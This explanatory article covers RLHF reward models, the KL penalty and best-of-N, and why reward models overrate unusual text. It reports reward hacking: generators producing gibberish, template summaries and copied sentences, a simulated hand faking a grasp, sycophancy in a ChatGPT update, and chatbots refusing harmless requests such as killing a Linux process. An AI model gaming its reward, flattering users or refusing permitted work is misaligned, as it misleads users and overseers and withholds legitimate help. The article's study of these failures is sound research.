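# How a reward model that is not tied to the base model's distribution affects a generator trained with RLHF

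## What are the parts of RLHF, and what can tie a reward model to the base model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of text. People compare pieces of text, a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which piece they would choose, and the language model then trains to produce text that the reward model scores highly. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to large pretrained language models. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) described it as the central method for fine-tuning the leading models, such as GPT-4, Claude and Llama 2-Chat.

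The reward model only approximates people's judgments. It learns from a limited set of comparisons, and during training the language model can drift towards repetitive, strange or unreadable text that is unlike anything in that set but still scores well. How easily this happens depends partly on what connects the reward model to the model that training started from. The two can be connected in several ways, and a system can have one of these connections without the others.

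### From base model to reward model

A base model is a network trained only to predict text. It reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying these probabilities along a response y to a prompt x gives the probability of the whole response:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The same network can therefore write text, by drawing one token after another, and put a figure on how likely any given text is.

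Base models continue text and do not reliably answer requests, so developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which is more next-token training on examples of the wanted behaviour. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT, an early instruction-following system, on about 13,000 prompts with answers written by contractors. Developers then continue training one copy of the fine-tuned model, which becomes the generator, called the policy in RL papers. They freeze another copy as the reference model and use it to measure how far the generator has moved. Some developers skip supervised fine-tuning and use the base model itself as the reference.

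Developers next collect comparisons by sampling two or more responses to the same prompt and asking a person which is best. Ziegler and colleagues showed four at a time so that the labeller had to read the prompt only once. They had earlier tried ratings from 1 to 10, but the scores drifted during training as labellers got used to the new output. Comparisons are noisy too. On two of the tasks, the researchers themselves picked the same best response out of four only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

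Developers build a reward model by replacing the output layer of a language model. A language model has a backbone, which turns the text so far into a list of numbers (the hidden representation), and an output layer, which turns that list into next-token probabilities. The replacement layer turns the list into a single number, the reward. The GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues used has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and hidden representations of 1,280 numbers, so its output layer has about 64 million weights, while a reward layer on the same backbone needs only 1,280. The reward layer's weights start out random, and training then adjusts them, normally along with the backbone. This method is still in use, and *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) describes replacing the output layer with one linear layer.

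Training also needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that a person prefers response A to response B at

P(A over B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where r is the reward and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For each comparison the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the choice the person actually made:

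loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

If the two responses have equal rewards, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response's reward is higher by 2, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it is lower by 2, the loss is 2.13. Training lowers the average loss over all the comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues compared four options rather than two, so the denominator in their version sums over all four.

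This loss depends only on the differences between rewards, so adding 100 to every reward doesn't change it. Developers therefore set the zero point themselves. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, rescaled rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 on text from the reference model. The loss also has no term for how probable a response is as text. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most reward models have no regularisation (an extra term to restrain what they learn) beyond this loss.

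### Training against the reward

In the last stage, the generator writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an RL algorithm changes the generator's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. This problem is simpler than most in RL because, as Lambert explains, the whole response counts as one action, the reward comes once at the end, and the response does not determine the next prompt.

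The classic algorithm for this stage is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). For each token, PPO estimates an advantage, meaning how much better things turned out than expected. The expectation comes from a further learned network, the value function. PPO then makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so, and it limits the size of each step. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the quantity to maximise as the average of

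min(ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage),

where the ratio is the token's new probability divided by its old one. Take ε = 0.2 and a good token that had a probability of 10%. Raising it to 12% improves the objective, and raising it further brings no extra gain. But the old probability here belongs to a recent version of the generator, a point that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, are careful to make. The next round starts from wherever the last one ended, so PPO's limit slows the generator down without holding it near the reference model.

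Best-of-N sampling uses the reward model without RL. It draws N responses from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest reward. A larger N selects more strongly for high reward, but every response still comes from the original model.

Both methods shift the distribution of text, and the standard measure of the shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two models P and Q it is

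KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) × log(P(y) / Q(y)),

the average log ratio between their probabilities, taken over text from P. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and identical models have a divergence of zero. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, use an example small enough to work by hand. A model has two possible outputs, each with probability 0.5, and the reward favours the second. Best-of-2 returns the first output only if both draws produce it, so the probabilities become 0.25 and 0.75. The divergence from the original model is

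0.75 × log(0.75 / 0.5) + 0.25 × log(0.25 / 0.5) ≈ 0.304 − 0.173 = 0.131 nats.

In this example, best-of-4 gives a KL divergence of 0.459 nats, and no N gives more than log 2, about 0.693. Many papers instead use the formula log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 0.193 for N = 2 and grows without limit as N increases. Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is an upper bound on the true value. It is close to the true value when every response is very improbable and N is not too large, which is often roughly true of long texts.

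The divergence depends on the order of the two models. Suppose the reference model writes gibberish once in a thousand tries, and the generator learns to write it half the time. The divergence is 2.76 nats when averaged over the generator's text, but 0.69 when averaged over the reference model's text. If the reference model wrote gibberish only once in a million tries, the average over the generator's text would rise to 6.21, while the other would stay at 0.69. RLHF normally averages over the generator's text, so the divergence is large when the generator often writes what the reference model almost never would. This version is also easy to estimate by sampling text from the generator and averaging its log probability minus the reference model's.

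### Four ties

A developer can tie the reward to the starting model through shared weights, shared data, the reward formula, or the generator's training objective.

Sharing weights means starting the reward model from one of the checkpoints that the generator descends from, which is common practice. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes the usual reward model as the supervised model's backbone with a single linear layer on top. The two networks normally train separately after that shared starting point. Ziegler and colleagues tried to train them as one network with two output layers. They gave up because they had at most 60,000 labelled samples for the reward but 2 million training episodes for the generator, and could not keep one network good at both tasks.

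A reward model made from a language model does not necessarily penalise nonsense, because the developers removed the layer that gave nonsense a tiny probability. The backbone's outputs may well still indicate that a text is odd. But the reward layer takes one weighted sum of those outputs, and the loss adjusts that sum only to rank the responses that people compared. If none of those comparisons depended on whether the text was readable, the sum need not reflect readability, and an absurd string can get any score, including the highest. Training can also change the backbone. According to *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024), a randomly initialised reward layer can distort the features learned in pretraining. To counter this, the paper keeps the old output layer alongside the new one and continues training it to generate text. Even then,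 the score comes from the reward layer and does not measure how likely the text is.

The tie through data depends on which model wrote the compared responses. In the standard recipe described in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), the supervised model writes both responses in each pair. A reward model trained on those pairs has therefore been trained on the kind of text the reference model writes, whichever network it was initialized from. Having one tie does not guarantee the other. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from six different language models on UltraFeedback, a public collection of comparisons. Because all six used the same fixed collection, it could not have consisted of each model's own output.

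The same paper shows how the formula can vary while everything else stays put. Its explicit reward model has a linear reward layer of the kind described above. Its implicit reward model keeps the original output layer and computes the reward from probabilities:

r(x, y) = β × log(q(y | x) / ρ(y | x)),

where q is the model in training, ρ is the frozen reference model and β is a positive constant. Both kinds can start from the same network and use the same comparisons and the same Bradley-Terry loss. With β = 0.1, a response that q finds ten times as likely as ρ does earns 0.23, and one that it finds a tenth as likely earns −0.23. The reference model's probability is now part of the reward, though perhaps in a weaker sense than one would first think. A response that both models find equally improbable earns exactly zero, however absurd it is, because the ratio measures a change in likelihood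 and not likelihood itself.

A reward model with any of these three ties is an anchored reward model. The tie through the objective leaves the reward model alone and acts on the generator. During RL the generator trains on a modified reward,

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)),

where π is the generator. Averaged over the generator's responses, the subtracted term is β times its KL divergence from the reference model, hence the name KL penalty. Suppose the generator is a thousand times as likely as the reference model to write some response. The log ratio is 6.9, so with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.69. On the scale of Ziegler and colleagues, where rewards have variance 1 on the reference model's text, that is about two thirds of a standard deviation. With β = 0.03, which they used for summarising Reddit posts, it is 0.21.

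A KL penalty works with any reward, whether or not the reward is tied to the base model. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the human labels with a small, separate sentiment classifier network. It was trained on Amazon reviews, which were unrelated to the generator's training text. The penalty still compared the generator with a language model fine-tuned on books.

### How early systems combined the ties

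The main experiments of Ziegler and colleagues used three of the four ties. Their reward model started as the reference model with a random final layer, their first comparisons were all between samples from the reference model, and their generator trained under a KL penalty. In some runs they also collected comparisons of the generator's new responses during training, so the data moved away from the reference model. Each time they retrained the reward model on the larger collection, they still started from the reference model with a new random final layer.

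The researchers used the penalty for several purposes. It kept the generator's output varied and within the range of text where the reward model was still valid. In the two style tasks, it was also part of the task definition. Labellers chose the continuation that was most "positive and happy", or the most vividly descriptive, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The reward model had not been trained to judge coherence, so it is not very surprising that the generator produced gibberish in a run without the penalty.

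In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a model on Reddit summaries and used it to write the initial summaries for comparison, to supply the starting weights of both the generator and the reward model, and to serve as the reference in the KL penalty. The comparison data tied the reward model to this fine-tuned model only partly, because it also included summaries by the original Reddit posters, by various baseline systems and by later versions of the generator. One reason they gave for the penalty was that it was meant to keep the generator's outputs from differing too much from those the reward model had seen in training.

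The tie through weights was looser in InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues trained generators with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, but their reward model had 6 billion, so it could not have started from the largest generator's weights. Most of the comparisons used to train the reward model came from supervised models, and some came from models already trained with PPO.

Newer recipes make it harder to say which checkpoint a reward model should be tied to. Lambert describes leading models of 2026 as the product of many rounds of training that use both learned reward models and automatic checks of answers in areas such as mathematics. A KL penalty towards a reference model is still the most popular restraint in RLHF, but Lambert adds that the reference is sometimes a checkpoint from an earlier round of RL, which has already moved away from the base model.

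## Why can a reward model give high scores to unrealistic text?

A reward model learns from comparisons of text that is nearly all readable, but during RL it has to score whatever the generator writes. The comparisons don't determine how to score unusual text, so the reward model applies cues that worked on ordinary text, which can make the scores too high. RL then trains the generator to write more of the responses with the most inflated scores.

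### Scores that the comparisons leave open

The ranking loss depends only on score differences between responses that people compared. Suppose people compare responses A and B many times and choose A three times in four. The loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by log 3, about 1.1. Response C, the word "the" repeated two hundred times, appears in no comparison. Its score can be −10, 0 or +1,000 without changing the loss.

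*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) shows that training a generator directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, also leaves it free to favor text that nobody has judged. In the paper's smallest example, people have compared two responses twice and chosen each once. The loss is equally low for a generator that writes each of the two half the time and for one that always writes a third response, which nobody has judged.

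A single comparison can mislead a reward model more than no comparison would. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. People compare the first response with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. With probability 0.27, that one comparison favors the third response. If it does, the loss keeps falling as the third response's score rises further above the first's, without limit, and a generator trained on these scores would learn to produce the third response, whose true reward is 0. Real training stops long before any score becomes infinite, but the example shows how much noise a few comparisons can add where data is sparse.

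A reward model is a neural network that scores every response with the same weights, so an update that raises one response's score also changes the scores of other responses. Where those scores end up depends on the pretrained features, the random starting weights and the order of the data. Training several reward models on the same comparisons shows how much the scores vary by chance. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The accuracy of the 25 models on new comparisons from the same source had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time.

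Reward models can score the same text differently even when only their reward layers differ. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward layers trained on one frozen backbone with the same data. On benchmark responses, the variance of the ten scores averaged more than 4. That is a standard deviation of about 2, which is enough to turn an even comparison into a clear preference.

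### Cues that extend too far

A reward model scores unusual text by extending the patterns that separated good responses from bad ones in its training data. For example, an apology might add 0.5 to a response's score, so that the response would be preferred 62% of the time over an otherwise equal one with no apology. If every response in the data contains at most one apology, a reward model that adds 0.5 for every apology has the same loss as one that adds 0.5 only for the first. Under the model that rewards every apology, a response with ten apologies would score 5 points higher than an otherwise equal response with none, and would be preferred 99% of the time.

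In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann looked for cues inside a real reward model, which they call a preference model. It was a version of GPT-J, an open language model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on data from Anthropic's public collection of about 160,000 comparisons of assistant responses. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden representation as a sum of a few "features" from a large set, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable thing. They trained one on each of six layers, with about 32,000 features per layer. They took the 2,000 comparisons with the largest score gaps, estimated each feature's effect on the score, and checked the estimates by deleting the most influential features one at a time.

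Some of the features lowered the score in response to "I don't know", repeated text and parts of web addresses. Deleting the "I don't know" feature raised one response's score from 4.79 to 6.02. When the question was about the capital of France, "I don't know" scored −7.19, lower than an irrelevant joke. Other features raised the score and could be triggered by inserting matching text. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about Paris increased its score considerably. Adding a reply that the user was right and the assistant wrong had a similar effect, and also worked for questions about *Huckleberry Finn*, the largest mammal and the number of planets. Deleting the matching features removed much of the gain but often not all of it, so they are only part of the explanation.

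A reader of the post traced two of these cues to the training data by counting strings. In 1,139 comparisons, only one of the two responses contained "https://", and people rejected that response 940 times (83%). They rejected the response containing "I don't know" in 230 of 395 such comparisons (58%). The reward model had learned real patterns in the data, but these patterns are little help in judging whether a particular link is useful.

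The same reader asked whether the inserted phrases prove that the reward model judges ordinary text crudely, or only that it fails on text unlike its training data. Riggs thought the second was more likely for the thank-you phrase. As far as Riggs knew, in the training data the user says thanks and the assistant then answers politely, so the phrase was a reasonable cue there. The test text had the assistant say both lines.

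This was a weak reward model, as Riggs admits, and all the test prompts were short. It also had a feature that penalised repetition, so it had learned some protection against at least one kind of absurd text. A reward model can learn to penalise the kinds of bad text in its comparisons, but the comparisons can't contain every kind.

### Selection for errors

A response's score can be treated as its true quality plus an error. Positive and negative errors may average out over many responses, but picking the response with the highest score favors positive errors. If N responses have equal quality and independent errors from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, picking the highest-scoring one raises the expected score through error alone, by about 1.5 for N = 10, 2.5 for N = 100 and 3.2 for N = 1,000.

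If quality varies as well, the highest-scoring text tends to be both better than average and overrated. When quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 100 texts has an expected score of about 3.5, half of which is quality. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3 instead, the expected score is 7.9, but only 0.8 of that is quality.

In this simple model, selecting from more responses never lowers the expected quality. Quality can fall only if the large errors fall on bad responses, which off-distribution text makes likely. Suppose 99% of responses are ordinary, with an average quality of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.5. The other 1% are gibberish, with a quality of −3 and errors of standard deviation 5. Best-of-10 nearly always returns an ordinary response, and the average quality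 is about 1.3. With 100 responses, gibberish is selected about 12% of the time, but the ordinary responses selected are better than before, so the average rises to 1.6. With 1,000 responses, around ten are gibberish and one of them is selected about 60% of the time, so the average quality falls below zero even though the average score keeps rising. These numbers are invented, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the same rise and fall in quality in their scaling laws.

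*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that optimisation matters more than strangeness in producing high scores for unrealistic text. The researchers tested the reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark. GPT-5's answers scored +17.48 on average. Random strings of tokens averaged −3.42, and none outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. So this reward model correctly gives typical nonsense a low score, although its training loss doesn't force it to. The researchers then used RL to search for high-scoring text, without a KL penalty and with a set-up that let the search leave natural language. Two versions of the experiment reached averages of +33.64 and +43.78 with text that any reader would recognise as gibberish. In the higher-scoring version, the average was −18.15 before training, and by the end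 all 800 test responses outscored GPT-5's.

Ordinary RL updates can find gibberish that the reward model scores highly. But an ordinary RLHF generator starts from fluent text, so this gibberish would probably be much harder to reach.

Selecting for high reward also favours wrong answers that look well reasoned. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a long, multi-step mathematical answer that scored in the 99.8th percentile of all responses, even though it was wrong and ignored the required format.

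### Errors become easier to find

Unlike best-of-N, RL changes the model that generates the responses. Suppose the generator initially uses some overrated pattern in one of every 10,000 responses. Only about one in twenty batches of 500 responses will contain it. But once the pattern gets a high score, the update makes it more likely, and after ten doublings it appears in about one in ten responses. Variations on it become common too, and some may be even more overrated. Meanwhile, the comparisons still mainly cover the text that the generator used to write.

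More comparisons of the old kind may not help. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that a reward model can't reproduce people's judgements exactly. With unlimited data, training then finds the best approximation for the text in the comparisons, and a different approximation would be best for the text that the generator writes later. They illustrate this with a toy task in which a response is a point on a plane and the reward model is a network with just four hidden units. The reward model ranked points from the starting generator accurately, but its accuracy fell quickly as the generator moved. The true reward improved at first and then got worse. (Their remedy is importance weighting, which gives the old comparisons new weights.)

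Eisenstein and colleagues found something similar in language models. As RLHF on Reddit summaries went on, their 25 reward models agreed less and less about how to rank the generator's responses, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

Rewards based on rubrics, which are written lists of criteria, can be affected as well as learned reward models. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training reward and a separate gold score on medical questions rose together until about step 240. The gold score then declined while the training reward kept rising, and the gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points.

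However, the reward can stay reliable as the generator changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports training a small generator against a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. All 25,600 answers in a run were checked against an answer key that the judge had never seen. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy. This is encouraging, but 100 steps is a short run, and style has less room to inflate scores on questions with one correct answer than in open-ended writing.

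### How much accuracy do reward models lose?

Most benchmarks measure how often a reward model correctly ranks the two responses in each of a fixed set of pairs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that this measure can be misleading, because RLHF applies the reward model only to the generator's current output.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, altered the prompts and responses of an existing benchmark in 28 ways that should leave the correct ranking unchanged, or nearly so. They added quotation marks, for instance, or typing errors, or paraphrased the text. A reward model trained in the standard way lost accuracy on every type of prompt:

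| Type of prompt | Original text | Altered text |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% |

Paraphrasing lowered this model's accuracy on chat by only 5 points, so the more artificial changes caused most of the drop. Leading reward models also lost accuracy, and some fell below the 50% that guessing would give. In the benchmark's mathematics problems, the correct answer always appears in a box and the wrong one under a heading. Swapping the two formats reduced one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so it had evidently been relying partly on the box.

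A reward model can face shifts in human preferences as well as in text. *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow diverse preferences, and the best of 24 reached only 69.97% on pairs. The test uses only realistic text, so the result isn't direct evidence about gibberish, but it shows how narrow a good reward model's competence can be.

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) distinguish a shift in prompts from a shift in responses. RL on a fixed set of prompts shifts the responses. When they tested reward models on datasets from other sources, where both prompts and responses had shifted, average accuracy fell for all three language models they had fine-tuned.

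These tests mostly involve much milder changes than a generator's drift into unreadable text, and accuracy already falls substantially. None of them measures accuracy on the output of a generator that has drifted that far.

### Ignorance and wrong cues

Papers often use "reward hacking" for two different problems, which Rafailov and colleagues list as separate explanations. In the first, the generator writes text that is hardly covered by the comparisons used to train the reward model, so its score is little more than a guess. In the second, the reward model gives higher scores for a feature that doesn't make the response better, which can happen even in ordinary text.

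Reward models can easily learn to rely on the wrong cues. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) wrote pairs of responses that differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Reward models' choices conflicted with those of the majority of human judges in 39.4% of cases across the five features, and in more than 50% for jargon and vagueness. In 2,500 of the comparisons used to train these reward models, when only one response used a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. A modest tendency in the data was apparently enough to make the reward models rely on these features too much.

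Comparing reward models trained with different random seeds is a rough way to tell the two problems apart. Their scores should differ where the comparisons don't determine a score, and agree where the models have learned the same wrong cue from the data. Eisenstein and colleagues found both patterns. Combining several reward models corrected some errors, but all of them overrated certain formulaic answers, and the generator learned to write those. The test isn't perfect, because reward models with similar pretraining may give similar scores even where the comparisons don't determine them.

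If the reward model gives unrealistic text a high score because its training comparisons didn't cover such text, a developer can keep the generator near text they do cover, collect new comparisons of the generator's current output, or lower the reward where the reward model is uncertain. If the reward model learned a wrong cue, the developer needs better comparisons of ordinary text, or training that stops the model from relying on the cue. New comparisons won't help if the people making them also favor the cue.

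Another reader of Riggs and Brinkmann's post concluded that fine-tuning should change a model's output distribution only a little. On this view, the base distribution acts as a prior, a starting estimate of which texts are reasonable, and a generator that moves far from it will run into "unintended optima". This is a sensible protection against the reward model's ignorance, but it helps less with wrong cues, because the reference model already writes many long, vague or flattering answers. If 10% of its answers are flattering, a generator can raise that share to 90% with a KL divergence of only about 1.8 nats, compared with 6.2 nats for raising gibberish from one in a million answers to half.

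## What happens to a generator's outputs when it is trained too hard on a reward model?

Training on a reward model usually improves a generator's text at first. Past some point, the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the text falls, which researchers call overoptimisation. The text can become unreadable, formulaic (with the same phrase or trick in every response), or fluent but misleading. Most of the detailed measurements date from 2019 to 2022 and come from models far smaller than today's, but some of the same failures have since appeared in commercial chatbots.

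### Unreadable text

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues published samples from a generator they had trained without a KL penalty to continue passages from novels. Its reward came from a classifier that estimated how positive the text was. One passage described a woman's love for a man who had given her a great deal. The original model continued it with ordinary, slightly clumsy sentences. The trained generator wrote "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", and its second attempt was identical. When the researchers added an entropy bonus, an extra reward for varied output, the samples differed a little from one another but were no easier to read ("Love this ride instantly tightly").

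With a KL penalty, the generator wrote normal prose but earned a lower reward. As it was allowed to move further from the reference model, its rewards rose and its text became less natural.

Image generators can break down in a similar way. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Kevin Black and colleagues rewarded an image generator for pictures that compress badly, and after enough training it produced only noise. In another run, they asked for a given number of animals and scored the results with a model that describes images. The generator learned to write text resembling the number into the picture, such as "sixx tutttles" above eight turtles.

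### Readable text that follows a formula

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues tested how far a summariser could be trained against a reward model before people liked its summaries less. They trained several summarisers against an early version of their reward model, each with a different weight on the KL penalty, and asked labellers to compare the summaries with those that Reddit users had written for their own posts. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, the reward model predicted further improvement, but labellers liked the summaries less. Eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences.

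One generator in this sweep reached a KL divergence of 250 nats. The summaries were supposed to stay under 48 tokens, so that is more than 5 nats per token. A typical token was therefore about 180 times as likely under the generator as under the reference model.

The supplement includes eight of this generator's summaries. All eight contain the words "negatively effecting", a run of three question marks, the misspelling "thoght", the insult "dumbass" and a "pls" near the end. Six contain "stubbornly". A post about a broken fridge became a complaint about a landlord who "stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair". Stiennon and colleagues point out that the summaries still give the rough gist of each post, which seems right. The generator had learned a template and filled it in with details from each post.

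The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist called this table "hilarious", because a reward model that otherwise matched people's preferences quite well had given top scores to one rude phrase. nostalgebraist doubted that the whole setup was necessary, and suggested that people could mark the words where a summary goes wrong. Developers could then train the model directly on those marks instead of reducing everything to one score per summary. A commenter on the post described letting a music generator drift on purpose, hoping that labelling the resulting bad pieces would improve the reward model. It didn't seem to work, because the generator kept finding slightly different versions of the same pieces.

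Quality also rises and then falls when the score comes from a fixed formula instead of a trained model. When Stiennon and colleagues selected summaries by ROUGE, a standard metric that counts words shared with a human-written summary, quality peaked earlier than with their reward models and at a much lower level.

A generator can also pick up a formula from the labellers. The summarisation models trained by Ziegler and colleagues learned to copy whole sentences from the source text. The figures below come from OpenAI's own account of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). The researchers judged accuracy themselves, on 30 summaries per model and dataset.

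| Source of summaries | Sentences copied, news | Sentences copied, Reddit | Accurate, news | Accurate, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 8.3% | 3.7% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.4% | 3.1% | 19 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| RL | 97.5% | 71.0% | 29 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then RL | 30.4% | 6.0% | 20 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| People | 3.3% | 1.1% | – | – |

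Labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying, and a copied sentence is nearly always accurate. The generator also copied selectively. Its news summaries normally began with the article's first three words 78% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time when those words were an uninformative preamble.

Labellers preferred the RL generator's summaries to human-written ones for 84% of news articles and 96% of Reddit posts. They also preferred a baseline that simply copied the first three sentences. The researchers disagreed and thought the human-written summaries captured the overall message better. The reward model had accurately predicted labels that were wrong. OpenAI's explanation is that labellers wanted to work quickly, and they could quickly check whether a summary copied the source text.

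The same project produced a stranger failure by accident. A coding error reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would normally give incoherent text, because the KL penalty is part of the reward, and reversing it pays the generator for drifting. But the same error also flipped the sign of the penalty, and the two reversals cancelled. In effect the generator trained on

−r(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)),

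which rewards text that people dislike but still penalises distance from the reference model. The instructions told labellers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the generator soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. As they put it, the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The penalty had done its job of keeping the text natural, which is a separate job from keeping it good.

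Formulas in more recent generators tend to be milder. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) identifies length, markdown formatting, emojis and certain recurring word sequences as patterns that generators exploit to raise their scores.

Stock refusals may be another effect of overtraining. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of the RLHF textbook, Lambert recalls that several chatbots released in 2023 refused harmless requests because of a single word. When asked how to kill a Linux process, one model replied that it could not help to harm "Linux processes or any other living being". Claude 2.1 gave a similar answer about Python processes. Lambert thinks it is inaccurate to blame the training method, as many people did at the time when they blamed "too much RLHF". The developers' data guidelines set the balance between safety and helpfulness, and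 instructions added at deployment also affect what a chatbot refuses. Such refusals have since become less common.

### Fluent text that misleads

A generator can learn to produce responses that are well written and varied but wrong, because people who compare responses sometimes choose the one that only looks better. Gao and colleagues mention an early example from robotics, in which a simulated hand trained on human feedback learned to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it.

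The best-known commercial example is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* lists it among the failures that over-optimisation causes and recommends OpenAI's May 2025 post, "Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy". The post is about an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering and that OpenAI began to withdraw within days. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it also included other changes, so it is weaker evidence about reward models than the laboratory experiments. It does show that a major developer can release a sycophantic model before recognising the problem.

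### How quality rises and falls

Human labels are too expensive for the thousands of measurements needed to trace the whole course of overoptimisation, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human labellers. This "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

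They then optimised a generator against each proxy, using either best-of-N or RL with PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. Most runs used a generator with 1.2 billion parameters. The gold scores have a variance of 1, and the generator's average score before training is 0. The KL penalty had a weight of zero except in the runs that tested it.

For each method a short formula fits the average gold score R. Both formulas use the square root of the KL divergence from the starting generator, d = √KL:

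best-of-N: R = d × (α − β × d)

RL: R = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α and β are fitted coefficients, and this β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. Roughly, α determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and β determines how soon it turns down. The RL formula can't be right very close to zero, where its slope becomes infinite. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

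Each curve peaks where its slope is zero, as an example with invented coefficients shows. For best-of-N, let α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. The slope, α − 2βd, is zero at d = α / (2β) = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats. The gold score there is 2 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.8. For RL, let α = 0.5 and β = 0.2. The slope, α − β − β log d, is zero at d = exp(α/β − 1) = exp(1.5) ≈ 4.5, or about 20 nats, where the gold score is about 0.90.

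| KL divergence (nats) | N needed for best-of-N | Gold score, best-of-N | Gold score, RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 150 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| 100 | out of reach | – | 0.39 |

In this example, best-of-N loses its whole gain by the time the KL divergence reaches 16 nats, but getting that far would require an impractical 24 million responses per prompt. RL has no such limit. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a developer can reach 100 nats just by continuing to train.

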